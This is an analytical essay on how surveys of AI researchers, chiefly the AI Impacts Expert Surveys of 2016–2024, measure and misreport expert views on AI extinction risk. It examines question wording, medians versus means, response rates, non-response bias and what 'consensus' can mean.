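# Surveys of AI researchers as evidence of expert consensus on extinction risk

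## The claim that experts agree, and the terms needed to judge it

The research group AI Impacts ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It asked people who publish in artificial intelligence what they expect from the technology, including how likely it is to end in human extinction or a disaster on that scale. In the first three surveys, the median answer to the questions about the worst outcomes was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Campaigners, journalists and policy researchers quote these figures as a measure of what experts think, and some also say that the experts agree.

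A typical version of the claim is that half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction. Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin brought it to a large audience in 2023. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, words it more carefully, saying that 48 percent of respondents to the 2022 survey saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The claim resembles one about climate change. NASA's *Do scientists agree on climate change?* says that 97 percent of actively publishing climate scientists "agree that humans are causing global warming and climate change". Both claims cite a percentage of experts on a grave danger, but the climate figure is the share who agree that something is happening, while the AI figure is the share who see at least a 10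 percent chance that something will happen.

### Accepting a proposition and giving a probability

NASA's 97 percent figure is the share of scientists who accept, rather than reject, one proposition, that human activity is warming the planet. Some of the studies behind the figure instead count published papers that take a position. The proposition concerns a cause already at work, whose effects instruments have recorded for decades.

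In the AI sentence, 10 percent is a probability that an individual respondent gave for an extremely bad outcome, and 48 percent is the share of respondents who gave 10 percent or more. Nobody in the survey had to accept or reject the statement "AI will cause human extinction", and a respondent who wrote 10 percent thinks the extremely bad outcome is nine times more likely not to happen than to happen. Respondents also had to suppose that "high-level machine intelligence", which did not exist when they answered, will exist at some point. The term means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

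The AI answers can be forced into the climate form by moving the probability into the proposition, such as "the chance of an extremely bad outcome is at least 10 percent". Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the main report on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025. By its figures, 38 percent of the 2023 respondents would count as accepting that proposition, down from 48 percent in 2022. With a threshold of 5 percent, the 2023 share rises to 58 percent. It is just as true to say that "62 percent of AI researchers put the chance below 10 percent", which sounds reassuring. The only reason to set the threshold at 10 percent is that it is a round number.

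A survey can also ask whether researchers agree with a statement. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues asked researchers in computational linguistics whether it is plausible that decisions made by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Grace and colleagues report that 36 percent agreed and 64 percent disagreed. This result has the same form as the climate sentence, but it is harder to interpret because one person may call a 1 percent chance "plausible" and another may not.

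When people are close to certain, it hardly matters whether they are asked how probable a claim is or whether they believe it. Someone who is 99 percent sure that humans are warming the planet also believes it, so both questions give much the same impression. The two questions give different impressions when people put the probability at 5 or 10 percent, as AI researchers typically do for extinction.

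### Reading a survey figure

A *subjective probability* is a number for how strongly a person expects something, such as a doctor's "70 percent" that a rash will clear by Friday. If a person gives many such numbers, others can check them against what happened. For example, it should rain on about a tenth of the days for which a forecaster said 10 percent. Nobody can build a record like that for human extinction. AI researchers call their own number p(doom). In *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Axios describes it as a best guess and warns that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Inside an AI lab, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. So a respondent who reached 10 percent by working through an argument may give the same answer as one who has no idea but is unwilling to rule extinction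 out.

Suppose five people answer 1, 2, 5, 10 and 60 percent. The *median*, the middle answer when they are put in order, is 5. The *mean*, their sum divided by five, is 15.6, mostly because of the one answer of 60. The real answers show a similar gap. On one of the 2023 extinction questions, 1,321 researchers gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, figures that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) uses as its point of comparison. IFLScience confused the two measures when it called the 5 percent the "mean prediction". A median of 5 percent means that the researcher in the middle gives disaster a 5 percent chance, not that 5 percent of researchers expect disaster, a misreading that AI Impacts warned against in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* At least half of the respondents therefore answered 5 percent or more, which is how Scientific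 American put the 2023 result in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, and at least half answered 5 percent or less.

The *response rate* is the share of people successfully contacted who answered the survey. It was 17 percent in 2022 and 15 percent in 2023. A low rate biases the results only if the people who did not reply hold different views from those who did. Statisticians call this error *non-response bias*. For example, if 15 people in 100 reply and half of them see at least a 10 percent risk, the survey result is 50 percent. If only a fifth of the other 85 would have said the same, the true share among all 100 is about 25 percent. The figure of a fifth is invented because the survey has no data on the views of people who did not reply.

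Who is in a sample can greatly affect the results. In the Harvard study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, audience members answered nearly the same extinction question as the researchers. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent, about three times the researchers' mean. The paper attributes the gap partly to the audience having chosen to attend, and partly to changes in the wording and answer format and to more than two years of AI progress between the two surveys.

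A *framing effect* is a change in answers caused only by a question's wording or format. Grace and colleagues report a large one in their 2023 survey. Some respondents estimated the number of years until high-level machine intelligence would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. Others estimated the probability that it would be feasible by fixed dates. Both groups were estimating points on the same probability curve, but the 50 percent mark was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second's.

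### Three things called consensus

The loosest use of "consensus" covers any majority opinion. If 51 percent of a field accept a theory and 49 percent oppose it, the philosopher Finnur Dellsén would call that a mere majority (*Disagreement and Consensus in Science*). The AI Impacts surveys contain clear majorities. In 2023, for example, 70 percent of the respondents who were asked thought society should prioritize AI safety research more than it did.

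Most listeners probably take "consensus" to mean near-unanimity on a stated proposition. Dellsén treats the 97 percent climate figure as a legitimate use of the word and thinks a demand for 100 percent excessive, since a field can have a consensus and still have some dissenters. He leaves the minimum level of agreement to context, but 38 percent is too low in any context. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites that figure as part of its evidence for "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophic outcomes from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human interests, are a significant threat that people should address. The paper also cites other evidence, including a 2023 statement on extinction risk with hundreds of prominent signatories, and its proposition is mild enough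 that someone who puts the risk at 3 percent could accept it. But a minority of respondents above a threshold cannot show a consensus. The 70 percent who wanted more safety research come closer to supporting the claim, though they are still only a majority.

The most demanding sense of "consensus" concerns how the agreement came about. Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, argued in a 2025 editorial that the public takes the word to mean something like an opinion poll result, while scientists mean that independent lines of inquiry have led to the same conclusion. Thorp prefers "convergence of evidence". The anthropologist John Hawks, who discusses the editorial in *Consilience, convergence, and consensus*, doubts that a new name would help. Researchers in one field often share advisers, funders and reviewers, so their lines of inquiry may be less independent than they look.

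*The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, by Boaz Miller, sets out a related distinction drawn by the social epistemologist Steve Fuller. In an essential consensus, a group reaches a collective decision by shared standards of evidence. In an accidental consensus, individuals arrive at the same belief, each for their own reasons. The standard example of this is a random group of people answering a survey, who may not understand the question in the same way. AI researchers are not a random group, and Miller requires less than Fuller does. For Miller, shared formalisms, concepts and standards of evidence are enough, even if members differ in their deeper beliefs. AI researchers clearly share standards for deciding whether one model outperforms another. It is much less clear that they share any for deciding whether AI will cause human extinction, and their survey answers cannot settle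 whether they do.

Matching estimates can add little evidence when they share a source. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts extinction question and got an estimate of 10%. The models' answers likely reflect their training data, which include published expert polls. If so, the answers add almost no evidence beyond those polls.

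### If everyone answered 5 percent

Suppose every respondent to a survey puts the chance that AI will cause extinction at exactly 5 percent. They do not agree that it will, since each of them thinks it nineteen times more likely that it won't. Whether they agree that it won't depends on what counts as believing something. Some philosophers think that believing something is just giving it a high enough probability, and 95 percent is high. But in practice people often won't assert something merely because it is that probable. An engineer who gives a bridge a 5 percent chance of collapsing this year will close it, not tell the town that it will stand. Axios makes the same point about a 10 percent risk, which almost nobody would tolerate from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

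The imaginary respondents share an estimate of the size of the risk. Dellsén calls this a *credence-consensus*, "credence" being the philosophers' word for subjective probability. A group has one if a sufficiently high proportion of its members have credences between *c* − *ε* and *c* + *ε*, for some number *c* and some reasonably small margin *ε*. In the imaginary survey, *c* is 5 percent and *ε* can be as small as anyone likes. A credence-consensus can exist without a matching consensus in outright belief.

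The choice of *ε* matters a great deal when probabilities are small. A margin of five percentage points around 5 percent counts a person at 0.1 percent and a person at 9.9 percent as agreeing, although one of them thinks the risk is about a hundred times greater. The real respondents were also far more divided than those in the imaginary case. On the 2023 question about the overall impact of high-level machine intelligence, 42 percent put the extremely bad outcome below 5 percent, 20 percent put it between 5 and just under 10, and 38 percent put it at 10 or above, so no narrow band includes anything like 97 people out of 100. Even if everyone agreed on exactly 5 percent, we still wouldn't know how they arrived at it. People who had never studied the matter could settle on 5 percent simply because it sounds neither alarmist nor dismissive.

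The researchers who ran the surveys tend to rest their case on a weaker claim than a shared estimate. Katja Grace, the lead author, said in a remark reported by OODA Loop that a general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" is more telling than the exact percentage. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods adds that four differently worded questions got similar answers in 2023, with a median of 5 percent on three of them and 10 percent on the other. Taken this way, the surveys suggest that a large part of the field does not regard the danger as negligible. That claim is much more modest than "experts agree that AI may well kill us", and easier to defend. It still describes only the people who replied, and a median of 5 percent does not show how low the answers in the bottom half were.

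Judging such a figure therefore requires knowing whom the surveyors approached, who replied, and whether the others would have answered similarly. In 2022 the surveyors approached authors at two machine learning conferences, and in 2023 authors at six publication venues. Readers also need to know what event the question described, by what date and on what assumptions, and how widely the answers varied. The median would be 5 percent if everyone answered 5 percent, but also if one person did and the rest split evenly between zero and 50 percent. It also matters whether the respondents can know the answer. Grace and colleagues describe them as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", though they also consider them among the people best placed to make an educated guess. Émile Torres, a critic whom OODA Loop quotes alongside Grace, says surveys of AI experts "don't have a good track record"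 of predicting what AI will do.

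## The AI Impacts surveys: design, questions and results

The newest results in the series are from 2024, when 1,580 researchers took part. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their outlook as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The results came out late. At the end of October 2025, Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, was still promising them soon. The 2024 survey was smaller than AI Impacts' own 2023 survey, which 2,778 people answered, so AI Impacts cannot be right to present it as the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time. The 2023 survey is the better one to examine closely because it is larger, Grace and colleagues document it at length in their journal article, and most of the percentages people quote come from it or the 2022 survey.

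Polls of this kind predate the AI Impacts surveys. In 2012 and 2013, two philosophers invited researchers in artificial intelligence and its theory to answer a short online questionnaire. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025; first published 2016) reprints it as an appendix. The philosophers wanted to know how people in the field saw progress towards "its original goals of intelligent machines", and what effects they expected if the field got there. Respondents rated their own expertise from 0 to 9.

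Like Müller and Bostrom, AI Impacts surveys people by invitation only, but it selects them by a fixed rule, based on whether they published at certain venues in a certain year. In 2016 the venues were NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine learning conferences, and 352 people responded. By Grace's account, the resulting paper was the 16th most discussed of 2017 in any field. The 2022 survey went to a random half of the previous year's authors at the same two conferences, because AI Impacts had to share the email addresses with another survey. It received 738 responses. In 2023 AI Impacts invited all the authors it could reach from six venues. It kept most of the questions the same across the surveys so that changes in the answers would be meaningful.

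### Running the 2023 survey

The surveyors collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 at five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and in one journal, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The emphasis on conferences is normal because the field publishes most of its work there. One paper was enough for inclusion, and a graduate student with a single co-authored paper counted as much as the head of a laboratory. This rule leaves the surveyors little room to favour people who share their views. It also selects for skill at AI research rather than for having studied how AI might affect the world.

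Grace and colleagues found email addresses for 20,066 of the authors, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. They first sent a message announcing the survey and inviting questions about it. Most people received their invitation on October 15, followed by four reminders over the next eight days, and the survey closed on October 24. 3,270 people opened it, 2,778 answered at least one question and 2,650 reached the end.

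The surveyors ran a small experiment to decide whether to pay people for taking the survey, which took about 16 minutes. They offered $50, or a donation of equal value, to 5 percent of the addresses and nothing to another 5 percent. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the surveyors then extended the offer to everyone, including those first asked to answer for free.

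The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. This was meant to keep people from taking part because they worried about AI, or declining because they found such worries silly. But the emails named some of the surveyors and their institutions and linked to earlier surveys, so a recipient who already knew AI Impacts or followed the links could guess that there would be questions about catastrophe.

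Survey software showed each respondent only part of the questionnaire, chosen at random, and most questions went to between 5 and 50 percent of respondents. This kept the survey short while covering many topics, and it let the surveyors word the same question differently for different groups. When a question has few answers, this is mainly because few people saw it, though readers sometimes assume that most people refused to answer. According to AI Impacts, an average of 96 percent of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Because the questions were assigned at random, the people who saw a given question should resemble all respondents, apart from random error.

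Before the launch, the surveyors tested new questions in interviews with AI researchers and students. Grace describes asking test respondents in the AI Impacts series generally to say aloud what they thought a question meant and how they were reaching an answer. The surveyors also registered the survey and its analysis in advance, which makes it harder to choose a method that gives the results they want after seeing the data.

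Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also support work on the dangers of AI, funded the survey. A sceptic may suspect that surveyors with such backers would look for alarming answers. Grace replies that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little need to please anyone. She adds that much of the money raised for the survey went to respondents, and that it would be odd to spend about 100,000 dollars on reducing bias only to end up obliged to create it. Readers who doubt the surveyors' motives will not find this decisive. The public release of the full questionnaire and anonymized answers is a better safeguard, because anyone can check the wording and repeat the calculations.

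### Four questions about the worst outcomes

Four of the questions relate to extinction. Every respondent got the *general impact question* and had to answer it to continue. Respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, then judge how good or bad its overall effect on humanity will be "in the long run" by dividing 100 percent among five outcomes: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad. The question gives "rapid growth in human flourishing" as an example of an extremely good outcome and "human extinction" as an example of an extremely bad one.

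AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines high-level machine intelligence, and the surveyors used the same definition in 2023. Respondents were to ignore the parts of a task where being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury, and to consider what machines could do, not whether anyone would use them. Even respondents who thought such machines were centuries away, or impossible, had to assume they would exist.

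Near the end of the survey, respondents got one of three *extinction questions*, chosen at random. All three ask for the probability of something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in the cause and the deadline:

- The AI advances question asks about "future AI advances", with no deadline. About half of the respondents got this one.
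- The control question asks about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", also with no deadline. It went to about a quarter.
- The 100-year question asks about "future AI advances" again, but only "within the next 100 years". The remaining quarter got it.

If a terrorist group kills everyone with a virus that an AI system designed on the group's instructions, that counts under the AI advances question, and under the 100-year question if it happens within 100 years. It arguably does not count under the control question, because humans never lost control of the system. If a system instead escapes its developers and wipes out humanity in 2200, that counts under the AI advances question and the control question but not the 100-year question.

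The AI advances question is therefore the broadest of the three, and a consistent respondent would give it a probability at least as high as either of the others. Each respondent saw only one version, so consistency can be checked only by comparing the groups' answers.

None of the extinction questions is conditional on high-level machine intelligence ever existing, which makes them harder to compare with the general impact question. A respondent might think there is a 50 percent chance that such machines will ever exist, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if they do, and no danger from AI otherwise. That person should answer 10 percent to the general impact question and 5 percent to the AI advances question.

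Grace also responds to the concern that the survey primed people by focusing on catastrophe. According to AI Impacts, half of the respondents were asked about more everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction.

### The answers in 2023

The table shows the 2023 results. For the general impact question, the figures refer to the probability respondents gave to the extremely bad outcome.

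| Question | Number answering | Median | Mean | Share answering 10 percent or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General impact question | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances question | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Control question | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year question | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The last column needs checking because Grace and colleagues describe it in two ways. In the abstract, they say that 38 to 51 percent of respondents gave "at least a 10% chance" to outcomes as bad as extinction. In the section on the extinction questions, they say that 41 to 51 percent gave a "greater than 10%" chance. The difference matters because people like round numbers, so many respondents will have answered exactly 10%.

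Answers to the control question show that "at least 10 percent" is the correct reading, because the share must include people who answered exactly 10. The median of the 661 answers is 10 percent, so the 331st answer in order of size is 10, and at most 330 people, or 49.9 percent, can have given a higher number. The unrounded share in the preprint by Grace and colleagues is 51.4 percent, which is about 340 people. The label on the paper's chart of all four shares is consistent with this reading, as is the summary on the AI Impacts blog, which has "10% or more".

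The same liking for round numbers makes the medians less informative than they look. The median was 5 percent on the AI advances question and 10 percent on the control question, but the share of respondents who answered 10 or more differed only slightly, at 47 and 51 percent. Because 5 was the next popular answer below 10, this small difference moved the median from 5 to 10. The means, 16.2 and 19.4 percent, give a better idea of how far apart the two groups were. It is still strange that the control question got the higher answers, since it is narrower and ought to get lower ones.

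It is also strange that the general impact question has the lowest mean. One would expect higher answers, since the question assumes that the machines exist and "extremely bad" seems to cover at least as much as "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The format may be part of the reason, because respondents had to divide 100 percent among five outcomes instead of giving a single probability. A quoted mean is of little use without the wording of the question.

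Grace also infers a minimum for the median view by comparing the versions. If the median is already 5 percent for catastrophe within 100 years, then the median researcher in the whole pool presumably puts the chance of catastrophe from AI, at any time and from any cause, at 5 percent or more. This inference is sound for the respondents, if they meant what they wrote, and it does not require the four questions to agree exactly.

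On the general impact question, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. The median probability was 10 percent for the extremely good outcome and 5 percent for the extremely bad one. Of the respondents who thought good outcomes more likely, 48 percent still gave the extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5 percent.

Some of the survey's other answers might surprise a reader who knows only the extinction figures. Fifty-five percent of respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks come "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" from misunderstanding AI research. Thirty-five percent said that slower AI progress than the current pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38 percent chose faster progress. Respondents also read a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument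 that an advanced AI system may carry out a request to the letter even where the result is not what the person had in mind. Fifty-four percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. These answers are consistent with a 5 percent chance of disaster, since a person can hold that view and also think that most public worry is confused or that faster progress would do more good than harm.

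### What changed from 2016 to 2023

Only the general impact question can be compared across all three earlier surveys. The median probability of the extremely bad outcome was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The median for the extremely good outcome fell from 20 percent in 2016 to 10 percent in 2022 and stayed there in 2023. The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 68 percent in 2022 and 70 percent in 2023.

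The median stayed at 5 percent between 2022 and 2023, but the answers changed considerably. The mean probability of the extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share of respondents who gave it 10 percent or more fell from 48 to 38 percent. If about a dozen more of the 559 people who answered the question in 2022 had said 10 percent, that year's median would have been 10 percent. The reported estimate of the risk would then have doubled between 2016 and 2022 and halved again by 2023, on almost the same data.

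Answers to the extinction questions do not show that AI researchers became less worried about extinction in a year that included the launch of ChatGPT and two widely publicized open letters on the dangers of AI.

| Question | Number answering in 2022 | Mean in 2022 | Mean in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General impact question | 559 | 14% | 9% |
| AI advances question | 149 | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Control question | 162 | 20.5% | 19.4% |

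The medians of the AI advances question and the control question did not change either (the surveyors added the 100-year question only in 2023). The 2022 groups were small, so chance could shift their means by three or four points. A drop of five points on the AI advances question would probably still have been visible, but its mean rose slightly.

Grace and colleagues note that the mean probability of the extremely good outcome on the general impact question fell as well. Respondents in 2023 put less probability on both ends of the scale and more in the middle, which does not suggest growing reassurance about AI. The expansion of the survey from two venues to six is unlikely to explain the shift, because respondents from the new venues gave answers similar to those from the old ones. The cause remains unclear. Anyone who cites the fall from 48 to 38 percent as evidence that the field is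 less worried about extinction should add that answers to the most direct questions about extinction show no such fall.

### Extinction, or something as bad

None of the four questions is specifically about the probability that AI will kill everyone, although people usually call the results estimates of "extinction risk". In the general impact question, extinction is only an example of an extremely bad outcome, so a respondent could also have had in mind a permanent worldwide dictatorship, or a war that destroys most of civilization but leaves survivors. The extinction questions are narrower, since the only alternative to extinction they include is a similarly severe and permanent loss of power by the human species. They still cover futures in which billions of people are alive but machines make every important decision.

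Grace lists the grouping of extinction with disempowerment among the most serious limitations of the AI Impacts surveys. The surveyors chose this broad wording because they cared about any event that would amount to the end of humanity, whether or not everyone died. As a result, an answer doesn't show how much of the probability is for extinction. Two researchers could both answer 10 percent even if one thought extinction ninety times as likely as the other did. The first might assign 9 percentage points to extinction and 1 to disempowerment, while the second assigned 0.1 to extinction and 9.9 to a future in which humans live on without any say.

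The extinction questions give only an upper limit on respondents' estimates of literal extinction from AI advances. The probability of extinction cannot exceed the probability of extinction or disempowerment, so if respondents were consistent, their median for literal extinction is at most 5 percent, and at most 47 percent of them would put it at 10 percent or more. These answers are consistent with a median of 4 percent or of a small fraction of 1 percent.

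Grace suspects that the share belonging to literal extinction is low. Some respondents wrote about other risks in their open-ended comments, and in her experience AI researchers tend to voice more concern about issues other than extinction. Both observations are informal, but another of the survey's questions provides slightly more evidence, though it is mixed. The surveyors asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations drew "substantial" or "extreme" concern from 73 percent, which fits the idea that many researchers have dark futures other than extinction in mind. But a scenario in which powerful AI with badly set goals causes a catastrophe drew extreme concern more often than one in which such systems reduce the role of humans in making decisions. If most respondents had been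 thinking of disempowerment when they answered the extinction questions, one might expect the reverse. This evidence is also weak, because a scenario may concern people either because it is likely or because it would be terrible, and a catastrophe need not kill everyone.

Answers to the general impact question were close to those on the extinction questions. Grace and colleagues suggest this may mean that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents imagined involved extinction or comparable disempowerment, rather than some lesser disaster. The medians support this better than the means, which differ by 5 to 10 points. Even if this is right, it links "extremely bad" outcomes only to extinction and disempowerment combined, and doesn't show how likely respondents thought each was.

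A government deciding whether to spend money on preventing the worst outcomes of AI has reason to care about both extinction and disempowerment, and Grace says the distinction between them is unimportant for many purposes. It matters when a headline reports the result only as "risk of extinction". Grace also points out that the two outcomes may bring different causes to mind. Extinction suggests weapons, plagues or hostile machines, while disempowerment could happen gradually, as people hand over one decision after another. A reader who sees only "extinction" may then picture a kind of event that many respondents did not have in mind.

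## Who answered and who did not

Most of the researchers AI Impacts invited did not respond, so these percentages describe only the minority who did. Most critics suspect that nonrespondents worry less about AI, which would mean the surveys overstate concern in the field, but nonrespondents could also worry more.

### From 21,800 names to 2,778 answers

The surveyors had working email addresses for 18,459 of the roughly 21,800 authors on their 2023 list. Among those with working addresses, 18 percent opened the survey and 15 percent answered at least one question. The respondents make up 13 percent of the original list.

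About 15,700 people with working email addresses gave no answers. Of these, 97 percent never opened the survey, so they had not seen its questions. Some probably never saw the invitation either, since an address can accept mail that goes to a spam folder or that its owner no longer reads. The other 3 percent, 492 people, opened the survey but answered nothing.

Scientific American spoke to two researchers who did not take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined, objecting that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the email, as she generally does when strangers ask her to do extra work. Refusals like Dietterich's probably raise the survey's risk estimates, because people who find the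 questions alarmist are likely to give low answers. Ignored invitations have no obvious effect on the estimates, though Mitchell suspects that they tilt the sample towards junior people, who get less email. Some critics did answer, including Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, who later regretted taking the survey because he thought it encouraged baseless speculation about extinction.

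Grace and colleagues consider a 15 percent response rate typical for a large expert survey. They cite Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median rate was 26 percent and the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was around 10 percent. Hamilton wrote for businesses more than twenty years ago, so this is only a rough guide. Other surveys of AI researchers are a closer comparison. About 20 percent of those invited took part in a 2019 survey of authors from NeurIPS and ICML, while the 2022 survey of computational linguists reached 5 percent of its target population and a later one from University College London got 4 percent. Medical journals are stricter, and JAMA generally expects at least 60 percent.

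The surveyors seem to have done about as well as others in their position at getting people to respond, and better than some. This is evidence against carelessness, but it doesn't show that the results are unbiased. If every survey of AI researchers misses most of the field, all of them may be biased in the same direction.

### The 162 answers of 2022

The response rate of the 2022 survey caused a separate dispute. The claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of extinction from losing control of AI comes from a question in that survey that 162 people answered. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (May 2023), Mathias Sundin divided 162 by the 4,271 people AI Impacts had contacted and gave the question's response rate as 4 percent.

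The division is correct, but 4,271 is the wrong number to divide by. AI Impacts explains on its page about the 2022 survey that it asked a subset of participants one of two extinction questions, chosen at random. Another 149 people answered the AI advances question instead. Suppose a pollster rings 1,000 people and 170 agree to talk. If the pollster asks half of them about taxes and half about schools, only 85 will answer about taxes, but the response rate is still 17 percent. Sundin also divided 162 by the 738 people who answered any part of the survey and called the result, 22 percent, low, but most of those people never saw the question.

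The response rate for the extinction questions in 2022 was lower than the survey's overall 17 percent, because many people left early. Only 73 percent of respondents (536 of 738) reached the end, and they make up 12.5 percent of everyone contacted. If the extinction questions came near the end, as they did in 2023, the people who saw them were a random subset of roughly those 536. More than 90 percent of the people who saw a question answered it, so the effective response rate behind the 162 answers was probably 11 or 12 percent.

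According to Sundin, Yuval Noah Harari wrote in the New York Times that over 700 top academics had answered the question. Sundin was right that this is also an error, because that is the number who answered any part of the survey.

The small number of answers does reduce precision. For a share *p* among *n* randomly chosen people, the usual 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* at one half and *n* at 162, this gives 7.7 percentage points, so a reported "half" is compatible with anything from 42 to 58 percent of the people willing to answer such a survey. The 2023 survey put the same question to a larger group. Its 661 answers, with a margin of just under 4 points, had the same median of 10 percent, and 51 percent of respondents gave 10 percent or more. The 2022 result was therefore not a fluke of a small sample. But the margin of error covers only random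 variation in which willing respondents were sampled. Quadrupling the number of answers halves the margin without reducing any non-response bias.

### What the missing 85 percent could change

On the AI advances question in 2023, 47 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent. Only 15 percent of the people contacted responded, so those who gave that answer are about 7 percent of everyone contacted (0.15 × 47). The true share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 7 percent, if none of the nonrespondents would have said 10 percent or more, to 92 percent (7 + 85), if all of them would have. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about the people who did not reply.

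The gap between these two limits always equals the share of people who did not reply. A survey that just met JAMA's standard would still leave a gap of 40 points. Neither limit is believable. The 7 percent limit, for example, would require that none of the roughly 15,700 researchers who did not reply would have answered 10 percent. The calculation shows how much any such estimate depends on assuming that the people who did not reply resemble those who did.

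On the general impact question, 38 percent of 2,704 respondents, or about a thousand published AI researchers, gave the extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10 percent. Grace says people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. These answers show that assumption is false, even if the respondents don't represent the rest of the field.

The median of 5 percent is less secure, because only 58 percent of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome at least 5 percent on the general impact question. If only half of everyone contacted would do so, then at an overall response rate of 15 percent, the observed split of 58 to 42 would require about 17.4 percent of that half to reply and 12.6 percent of the other half, a ratio of about 1.4. If people who see at least a 5 percent risk were more than about 1.4 times as likely to reply as everyone else, the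 median for everyone contacted is below 5 percent.

The table extends this to larger differences. In each column, people at or above the threshold are more likely to reply than the others, by the factor on the left.

| How many times as likely to reply | True share giving at least 5 percent (general impact question) | True share giving at least 10 percent (AI advances question) |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 58% | 47% |
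| 1.4 times | 49% | 39% |
| 2 times | 41% | 31% |
| 3 times | 31% | 23% |

Response bias would have to be much larger to eliminate the worried minority than to move the median. Even if people who put the risk at 10 percent or more were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, they would still be nearly a quarter of the field. How far the median would fall depends on how many of the others would write 2 or 3 percent and how many would write zero. The bias could also run the other way. If people who give at least 10 percent on the AI advances question were 1.4 times less likely to reply, their true share would be 55 percent instead of 47.

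### How much the checks rule out

Grace's fullest defence is in AI Impacts' October 2025 FAQ. She accepts that some non-response bias remains but finds it "highly implausible" that people strongly motivated by concern about AI risk account for the 5 percent median. She cites several checks, some of which rule out more than others.

The vague invitation is one of the better safeguards, since 97 percent of the people who did not reply never opened the survey to see what it asked. Some may still have recognised the surveyors or their institutions. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different combinations of names and logos, including those of Oxford University, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders argue that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. Before reminders, the response rate was 8 or 9 percent for every logo. Grace warns that this was not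 a careful experiment, since she also varied other parts of the emails. Similar rates also do not prove that similar people replied, because the MIRI logo could have attracted some worried researchers and put off as many sceptics.

A comparison with 2016 is more persuasive. AI Impacts was almost unknown then and the response rate was somewhat higher, yet the median for the extremely bad outcome was the same 5 percent, so recognition of the group is unlikely to explain the result. However, a subtler kind of selection could have affected the surveys in every year. An email about "the future of AI progress" may appeal most to people who expect dramatic progress, and they may expect more harm from it as well as more good. Neither the vague wording nor the comparison with 2016 rules this out.

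In the 2023 survey, 95 percent of the people who answered any question reached the end. Grace calculates a worst case for the extinction questions, in which the 5 percent who dropped out were the least worried of all and the least worried 5 percent of those who remained skipped the question. The median would still be 5 percent, so annoyed sceptics quitting partway cannot explain the 2023 result. The same cannot be said of the 2022 survey, which 27 percent of respondents left before the end.

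Grace also infers that if few people left on seeing the questions about extinction, few would have ignored the invitation because they expected such questions. This inference is weaker, because someone who has already spent ten minutes on a survey, with a $50 reward for completing it, has a reason to continue that someone looking at an unopened email does not. The 492 people who opened the survey and answered nothing might also include some who disliked what they saw. They could see only the first three pages before the survey required an answer, and only the third mentions extinction, so many had probably left before reaching it. If all 492 would have given the extremely bad outcome less than 5 percent, the share giving 5 percent or more would fall from 58 to 49 percent. That assumption is extreme, but the nine-point drop would be enough to bring the median below 5 percent.

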